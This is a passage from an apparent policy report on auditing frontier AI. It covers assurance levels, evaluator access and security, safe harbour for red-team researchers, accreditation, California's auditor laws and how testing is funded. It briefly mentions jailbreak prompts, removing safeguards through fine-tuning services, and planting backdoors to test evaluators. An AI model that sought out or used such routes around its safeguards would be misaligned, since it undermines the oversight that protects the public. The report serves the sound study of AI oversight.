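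Developers object that long tests delay releases and occupy staff. A more awkward objection is that a model may change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators end up testing something different from what the public gets. One solution is to give evaluators an early version for the slow work of building tests, then a shorter period with the final version to check that the results still hold. The developer would have to freeze the final version for that period, which it may be reluctant to do when a competitor is about to release a model.

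### The four AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe the access evaluators receive, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence the resulting audit can support. More access doesn't always justify more confidence, because evaluators who see a model's internals for a week may still know almost nothing about the company that made it.

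| Level | Typical length | What auditors do | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Test several versions of one system, read selected documents and interview key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests, read records of its decisions and interview staff from many departments | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
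| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine anything of concern, including model internals, and monitor training and releases continuously | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Check hardware and tamper-evident logs, and inspect sites without warning | That the hardware and encryption have no hidden flaws |

At AAL-1, auditors of the virus claim could report that in three weeks they found no evidence of expert help. They would probably miss an ability that requires sophisticated elicitation, and they would miss anything the company deliberately concealed. At AAL-2, they could add that they had reproduced the company's biology tests and confirmed that the company released the same model they examined. This would catch a company that reported only its best results, but perhaps not one that kept a second, more dangerous model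 secret. AAL-3 auditors would probably find the second model, if it was large, because they would be tracking all major training runs. AAL-4 auditors should find it even if the company worked hard to hide it.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", with METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an early example. At the end of 2025, the few evaluators with more than public access had usually tested one model at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. "Audit" is a rather generous word for AAL-1, since people in some other industries wouldn't use it for such a limited exercise.

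*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later in the year could bring AAL-2 closer, depending on what the companies let the evaluators see.

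AAL-3 is harder because auditors have to detect anything the company hasn't shown them. To rule out a secret training run, they need to account for how the company uses its computing power, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. They also need automatic monitoring to detect when an update has made an earlier finding obsolete. AI companies change their systems far more often than aircraft makers do, and experts haven't agreed on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

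AAL-4 has to work even against a company or country that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check whether the United States and China were keeping an AI safety agreement. Auditors would need logs that nobody could alter unnoticed and chips that could produce proof of what they had run. In January 2026, the researchers guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

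### Theft, trade secrets and dangerous findings

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues studied these reasons, with support from Google, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. After consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere, they rated how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft or accidental leaks. The ratings are expert judgements that the researchers call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

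The worst outcome for a developer is probably the theft of its weights, because the thief could run the model without the safeguards around it. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That is a strong argument against sending evaluators a copy, but they can still do white-box testing by working with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

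Hurel and colleagues recommend environments from which nobody can export data, secure enclaves (sealed-off parts of a computer that protect the data and code inside them), and passwords that expire automatically when the evaluation ends. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, since someone could use it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. To reduce this risk, they suggest fine-tuning inside an isolated environment. A developer could also give evaluators a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so that their changes never reach customers.

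Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators work on site, reading sensitive documents in a supervised room at the company and using accounts that show them only what they need. Other industries do this routinely. For example, companies considering a merger let a small "clean team" examine confidential records and keep its members out of decisions in which they could misuse what they learned.

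On-site work is practical today, but it could expose the evaluators' tests to the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use monitored company devices, but they also want to prevent the developer from watching the tests, in case it trains its next model to pass them. The company probably couldn't monitor the devices closely without seeing the questions, so someone else would have to do the monitoring. Secure enclaves could in principle hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

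Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they read. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk to trade secrets, since a rival could use the methods it reveals to build a similar model. Evaluators who work for several developers could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements help, as does dividing the work so that no single evaluator sees the whole training method. Developers already take a similar risk with their own engineers, who can leave for a competitor. The RUSI paper's examples of stolen secrets include the case against a former Google employee, whom US prosecutors accused of taking information about the company's AI computing systems.

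The evaluators' findings can also be dangerous. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to a criminal, even if the evaluators had protected the model itself well. Hurel and colleagues propose staged disclosure, under which evaluators must tell the developer about a dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours, and the two sides coordinate what happens next. This is sensible, but it shouldn't let the developer suppress the result, so the contract should also set a date after which the evaluators may publish at least the general finding, without the working details.

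These measures address most of the security objections, though they require money and staff time. A developer that still refuses access should have to explain which risk remains. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Without this rule, a company could get a better report by showing its auditors less.

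### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test public products on their own initiative don't need to negotiate access, but the company can take it away. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research. Testing whether a chatbot will produce something dangerous usually means asking for it, which breaks the rules whatever the motive. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A researcher whose account is closed can't study the model's conversations with other people instead, because most of them are private.

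Some researchers also feared lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues describe people who chose less sensitive problems, waited to see what happened to others, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. At a workshop later that year, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of research that never happened would help win legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Such examples are hard to find because people seldom write about studies they were afraid to do.

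Uninvited researchers who did go ahead produced useful work. They found weaknesses in how models handle less widely used languages, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Companies can also invite researchers in, but Longpre and colleagues complain that the companies choose whom to admit, may favour people with connections and sometimes never answer applications.

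Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal looking for help with a weapon and a researcher checking whether the model provides it may type the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that companies let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

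Traditional security researchers already have some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy helps someone who breaks into a chatbot's servers to find and report a flaw, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who shows that the chatbot gives racist answers or instructions for making a poison. It concerns only criminal charges, so a company could still sue researchers or close their accounts.

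In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, announced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it commit to "refraining from legal action" over authorised research and to supporting researchers if someone else brings a claim against them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. These commitments resemble the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but it isn't clear they would stop a company from suspending a researcher's account.

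OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control at the time. OpenAI selected the members of its outside testing network and decided what they worked on, and some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy protected people who looked for reportable vulnerabilities in its information systems, provided they did only what was needed to prove the flaw and notified the company before publishing. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The policy was better suited to reporting a security flaw in Anthropic's website than to measuring how often Claude gives dangerous advice, which takes hundreds of forbidden requests.

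## How testing organisations are accredited and registered

A developer that opens its records to outside testers needs to know that they are competent and will keep what they see confidential. Everyone else needs to know that the testers are both competent and impartial. These qualities are hard to judge from a report. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, complains that clients can't see from outside whether a company is equipped for this work. Brown would build an accreditation system first. Older industries have had such systems for decades. AI has a few new accreditation schemes, and California is setting up a public register of auditors, which has less demanding requirements than accreditation.

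### The chain of recognition

People who buy a coffee pot don't have to judge the laboratory that tested it, because a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can do that for them. ISO and IEC publish a standard for each kind of organisation involved, including testing laboratories and accreditation bodies.

| Organisation | Standard it must meet | What it does for a coffee pot |
|---|---|---|
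| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Assesses all the organisations below |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures the temperature of the handle |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines pots and judges whether they are sound |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decides whether the pot meets the safety standard |
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits how the factory controls quality |

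Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another, and those that pass accept each other's decisions. A British shop can therefore rely on a report from an accredited laboratory in Korea.

Each accreditation has a scope, which for a laboratory is a list of particular tests. A laboratory accredited to measure heat may not have shown that it can test for electric shocks. Similarly, an AI testing laboratory accredited for multiple-choice biology tests might not know how to test an agent.

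AI evaluators do several of the jobs in the table. METR acted as a testing laboratory when it measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its review of Anthropic's sabotage report was closer to an inspection, because it depended more on professional judgement. The firm that certified Anthropic's AI management to ISO/IEC 42001 acted as a management-system certifier. An organisation that wanted to do all three kinds of work would normally need a separate accreditation for each.

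### What an assessor checks in a laboratory

An assessor visiting a laboratory that tests coffee pots reads its procedures and watches a technician carry out the heat test. The assessor also picks an old report and tries to trace it back to the original readings, the technician who took them and the thermometer used. The laboratory is required to have the thermometer calibrated against a more accurate one. The assessor also checks staff training, the laboratory's estimate of its margin of error, and whether a manager who wants to please a customer could change a result. The assessor returns at least every two years.

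Much of the accreditation process used for laboratories in other fields would work for AI. An assessor could watch evaluators run a test and check whether they had recorded the exact version of the model, kept its full output and compared the automatic grader's scores with those of human graders. Checking whether the testing laboratory's results are right would be harder. Laboratories in other fields do this with reference materials, repeated measurements and proficiency tests, all of which are hard to supply for AI.

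A reference material is a sample with known properties, such as melting ice, in which a thermometer should read 0°C. No model has an agreed "true" hacking ability that a laboratory could check its test against, and developers keep updating and withdrawing their models. A model that anyone can download stays the same, so laboratories could all test it, but they would learn only whether their results agreed. An organiser could plant a backdoor in such a model and see which laboratories find it. That would be a fair test of one skill, though a planted backdoor may be easier to find than a fault that arose by accident in training.

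Repeatability means that a laboratory gets nearly the same result when it measures the same thing again under the same conditions. Because models answer partly at random, evaluators can expect only a similar average over many runs. Repeatable tests are even harder to do for agents because, as Brown told Fathom, they can encounter so many different situations. Outside auditors may have to test an agent's small components and judge the whole agent from those results.

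In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and scores each one's answer:

z = ( laboratory's result − reference value ) / standard deviation allowed by the organiser

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score below −3 or above 3 is a failure. If a handle is at 60°C and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a laboratory that reports 61.6°C scores 3.2, so it fails and has to find out what is wrong with its thermometer.

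If the item is instead a model that takes over a simulated computer network in 30% of attempts, and each laboratory can manage only ten runs, chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14.5 percentage points. The organiser couldn't fairly allow for less variation than that, so a laboratory could report anything from 10% to 50% and pass. A careless laboratory would often pass despite its mistakes. With 1,000 runs each, the acceptable range would narrow to about 27% to 33%. Laboratories can easily manage 1,000 runs of a short question, but not of an attack that would take a human expert 20 hours.

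More runs would not solve every problem. Organisers often use the participants' average as the reference value, so a laboratory that was unusually good at elicitation would score far above it and appear to have made a mistake. Laboratories may also score the same behaviour differently, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how far apart their figures could be even if their records were identical. The organiser could prevent these differences by fixing the tools, budget and scoring rule, but the test would then show only that a laboratory can follow instructions, not that it can bring out the full ability of an unfamiliar model.

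### ISO/IEC 42006

Firms that audit AI management are easier to accredit, because management auditing is an established profession. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 by setting requirements for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. These firms must use auditors who understand AI and its particular risks as well as auditing, and must allow enough audit time for the company's size and what it does with AI.

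An accreditation body can check an auditor's training, sit in on an audit, and compare the time spent with the time required, all without settling any scientific question about models. But an auditor can meet ISO/IEC 42006 without testing a model. The standard came out six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so the certificate is not evidence that the auditors met the new requirements.

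### Schemes for AI testers

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, planned to launch an AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The programme would accredit private firms that can test for AI risks in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring. The foundation promised a "meaningful and practical bar" for the firms, but GovInsider reported no detailed criteria or accredited firms when the programme was announced.

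The programme grew out of a project that had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, examining how businesses use AI in their products. A firm that passes may be very good at testing a hospital's chatbot but unable to judge whether a frontier model could help someone make a virus.

CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched an accreditation for testing the security of AI on 25 August 2026. It covers a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its staff, its testing methods and tools, its quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Applicants must be able to test the whole system, including the model's instructions, data sources, memory and connected tools. They must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to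 try to break into its systems, or apply for both at once.

CREST's emphasis on evidence is welcome, because a firm with impressive staff can still draw conclusions that its tests don't support. But CREST developed the scheme with its members, who are also the firms it will assess. One of them, Sentrium Security, said at the launch that it intended to apply. Tarre names no firm that had already passed.

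The British government has started with the profession as a whole. In a September 2025 roadmap, it planned to bring together a group of interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, describe the skills they need, and work out what information developers should give them. This could lead to professional certification or registration. It isn't an accreditation scheme, but some of this work has to be done before one can exist, since nobody can assess an evaluator's skills without deciding which skills matter.

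### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that made California the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 requires auditors to register. SB 813 lets them apply for a further designation if they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

From 1 January 2029, the California statute in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of the procedures a developer uses to follow its framework would probably count. A test of whether the developer's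 model can break into a browser probably wouldn't, because it examines the model rather than the developer's controls. The registration requirement may therefore exclude much of the work that METR, SecureBio and other evaluators do.

To register under AB 1405, an auditor supplies its contact details, a list of the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes this information, but the auditor can remove trade secrets from the procedure. An accreditation body would assess an auditor's competence, but the bill doesn't require the agency to do so before registering one, and the website must carry a notice that registration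 isn't an endorsement.

The law does set rules for auditors once they have registered:

- They may not conduct an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit is allowed.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
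- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- The team as a whole must have the knowledge and skills to do the audit competently.

The first rule might keep Accenture from conducting a covered audit of Anthropic, because Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, an auditor can accept a job at the company the day after the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

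AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a signed report with the scope, the results and the supporting evidence, as well as suggested remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. The report must also state whether the company followed its own safety procedures within the scope of the audit, and describe any important gaps in the access or evidence the auditor received. Knowing about those gaps would help outsiders a great deal, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which may help investigators after an accident.

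The auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available. Many questions about frontier models have no such standards, so the rule will probably have little effect at first.

Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate a reported violation and remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The agency may also refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors may not prevent their employees from reporting them or punish those who do. However, AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections. An audited company is unlikely to complain that its audit was too lenient, so the agency may hear about such an audit only from the auditor's own staff.

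Licensed accountants and accounting firms automatically satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence if they cover the required subjects and comply with their own profession's standards. California's accountancy board, not the agency, investigates complaints about them. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, and they have much more experience with independence rules than AI evaluators do. But the exemption also covers the requirement that the team have any specialised expertise the audit needs. Accountants' own standards require professional competence in general terms, and the accountancy board will have to decide whether a firm that understands company controls also understands AI.

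Registration may be expensive for small evaluators. The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a university laboratory. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge less.

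### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier, in which the agency does have to judge an auditor's competence. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation, or IVO, if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

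Before the agency suspends or ends a designation, it will have to follow procedures that consider factors such as false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods and on any changes to their governance or funding that affect their independence. They can redact this report to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

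SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO. The main incentive to do so is the law's effect on lawsuits, which legislators weakened as the bill developed. An early version would have made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified. A later version would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

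The final wording is much better than the earlier versions, which would have given great legal weight to the verdicts of organisations with no track record and few agreed methods. A court can now consider how good the audit was. How much protection a company will get is less clear, and Mondaq suggests only that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company that ignored a danger the audit had identified.

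Legislators also removed the part of the bill that dealt most directly with evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. Some standards would have covered compliance with the law, and others would have identified systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry. The final law requires the agency to set criteria for IVOs, taking existing standards into account, but does not require it to write standards for models.

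This avoids committing to a test that may soon be out of date, but it also means that two IVOs could use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, with no common standard to decide between them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies know a great deal about testing, but they will also help choose the criteria for the organisations that test them.

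### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines for the agency's work.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
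| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from doing covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 for the register in one place, but its list of deadlines gives the December date. Either way, in early December 2026 California was months away from registering its first auditor or designating its first IVO.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the resulting report recommends that the state license IVOs, whose designation is voluntary, and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies would no longer choose their own. UA.News' *California proposes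 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, which AB 1405 doesn't require.

The report would also revive the idea of state standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposal for the state to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. None of this has legal force unless the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

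### Who should oversee the auditors

Supporters of stronger oversight often point to company accounting. American accountants largely policed themselves until the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's auditor had earned large consulting fees from the company. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their finished audits, and can fine or bar them. An auditor who wants to please a client therefore has to consider what an inspector might find later.

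AI evaluators face similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always doubt the impartiality of a business whose clients pay for its assessments, and that accreditors are needed to make everyone follow the same rules. Fathom has an interest in this argument because it sponsored SB 813, but the argument doesn't rely on Fathom's credibility.

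A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, is closer to the accounting model than California's current laws are. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and review their audit results. It could suspend or revoke their licences, and would publish summaries of the audit findings. Anthropic has proposed that governments publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system.

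Industry groups doubt that the field is ready. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, raised concerns that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

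These are good reasons to be careful about requiring companies to buy audits, but weak reasons to oppose a register. Somebody has to write the missing rules of conduct, and AB 1405 contains some of them. The associations themselves wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and to face consequences for misconduct.

Differing state rules could make the cost problem worse. Illinois passed its own law on frontier AI audits in July (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). If other states follow with their own definitions of independence, an evaluator may have to register separately in each, and a developer may have to pay for several audits of the same procedures. To limit this, SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept equivalent audits done for other purposes. A single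 federal licence would do more, unless its requirements were so weak that states wanted to add their own.

Accreditation could also lock in bad methods. An assessor normally checks that a laboratory has a sound method and follows it, but perhaps nobody yet knows which AI testing methods are sound. In 2025, a laboratory could have run SWE-bench Verified perfectly, kept excellent records, and earned accreditation for a test with dozens of faulty problems. Clients might then have trusted its results more, and an unaccredited newcomer with a better test might have struggled to win work. The comparison with accounting is weaker here because accountants had shared rules for company accounts long before Congress created the oversight board, so its inspectors could check audits against those rules.

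An overseer has reason to regulate evaluators' conduct before their methods, because it can check conduct without a mature science of evaluation. It can find out whether an auditor has a financial interest in the company it audits, kept its records, or concealed that it had only three days with the model. The overseer could accredit methods one at a time, starting with those that different laboratories can already reproduce, and let each accreditation expire quickly.

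An overseer could also rerun a sample of finished tests, as inspectors re-examine company audits, and publish the mistakes it found. Evaluators would learn more from this than from a one-off check of their qualifications. The overseer would need access to the same models, including any that developers had since withdrawn, and inspectors at least as skilled as the evaluators. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, so many of the inspectors would have to come from the organisations they inspect.

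## Who pays for testing, what it costs and who is able to do it

An evaluator needs money for staff, computing power and security, and whoever provides it can influence what the evaluator tests and reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Developers, charitable donors and governments all pay for some testing, and researchers have proposed a common fund and a larger role for insurers.

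| Who pays | Why the payer might want accurate results | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It wants to find faults before its customers do | It can hire a more lenient tester next time |
| Donors | They have no model to sell | They may stop giving, or favour tests of the dangers that worry them most |
| Government | Voters may blame it for a disaster | It may also want its own AI industry to look good |
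| Pooled fund | No single developer chooses the tester | The developers together may control the fund |
| Insurer | It loses money if it underestimates a risk | It has little reason to study harms it won't have to pay for |

Vals AI, a company founded in 2024, charges developers to test their models. According to Inc. Russia, its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying to take the SAT, an American university entrance exam. But developers can look for an easier tester, because nobody decides which AI testers count the way universities decide which exams they accept. Vals has some protection against pressure to be lenient, because businesses also use its results to choose between models and would have no reason to trust a tester that passed every model. It also keeps its questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

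METR relies on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also receives support from the British AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. However, AI companies give METR access to their models and a large amount of free computing power. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in a report that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them.

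*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School report, sets out four options for developing evaluations. Governments can do the work themselves, hire contractors or give grants, or AI companies can do it. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a mixed arrangement, in which the company and the American government institute would design tests together and Scale would run them for developers of any size. Scale argued this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities, though the company also stood to gain the business.

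Insurers have paid for inspections since the 19th century. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). An AI insurer could charge less to developers that pass a credible test. Koivula and Tlaie think this would require strong liability laws, since a developer that doesn't have to pay for harm has little need for insurance. They also warn that AI could cause far larger and more widespread losses than a boiler. An insurer has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond the point that would bankrupt it.

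### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its pollution.

Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making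 up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
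- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Repeat measurements at plants under the old rules showed that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below that limit. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

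The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the measures as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the measures support each other. A higher fee alone wouldn't prevent bribes, for example, and repeat checks alone would do little if plants could still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency. They also found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply in other industries or countries.

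An AI evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, and there is little reason to think AI experts are immune to it. Gujarat's remedy of assigning auditors at random is harder to apply to AI. More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, and they all did much the same work. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and they specialize, so a random draw could send a hacking specialist to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses.

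Repeat checks would also be harder for AI than they were in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. AI evaluators don't have such standard instruments, and the developer may have changed the model by the time a second team arrives. The second team could rescore the first team's records, which would expose careless or dishonest grading but wouldn't show that the first team had done too little elicitation.

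Paying AI testers for accuracy could even do harm. As with proficiency tests, if there is no known right answer, a team that found a danger everyone else had missed might be marked wrong, and here it would lose money.

The experiment also relied on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. More honest reports from AI evaluators will make models safer only if developers have a similarly good reason to act on them.

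### A common fund for AI testing

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would copy two of the measures from Gujarat. The leading AI companies would pay into it, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so that the fund would grow with the industry. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, could provide the initial funding.

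The fund would also set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, and give assessors a protected way to report interference. It would rotate assessors among companies after a set period. Rotation is less certain to work than the rest of the plan, because Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. A lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could find work at another. The plan has no equivalent of the unannounced repeat visits, but the fund could easily add one for scoring.

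Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that rents its data centres may have little capital spending, and so would pay much less than a similar developer that builds them. Total spending on computing would be fairer, though companies might be reluctant to disclose it.

The fund would not by itself guarantee assessors enough access to models. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment and got only four days. More money would not have given it more time with the model. Companies that join the fund should therefore have to give access to whichever assessor it sends, for a period that the fund sets. They should also have to commit to several years of payments, because if a company could leave after a bad report,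 the fund would have almost as much reason to please it as a hired evaluator would.

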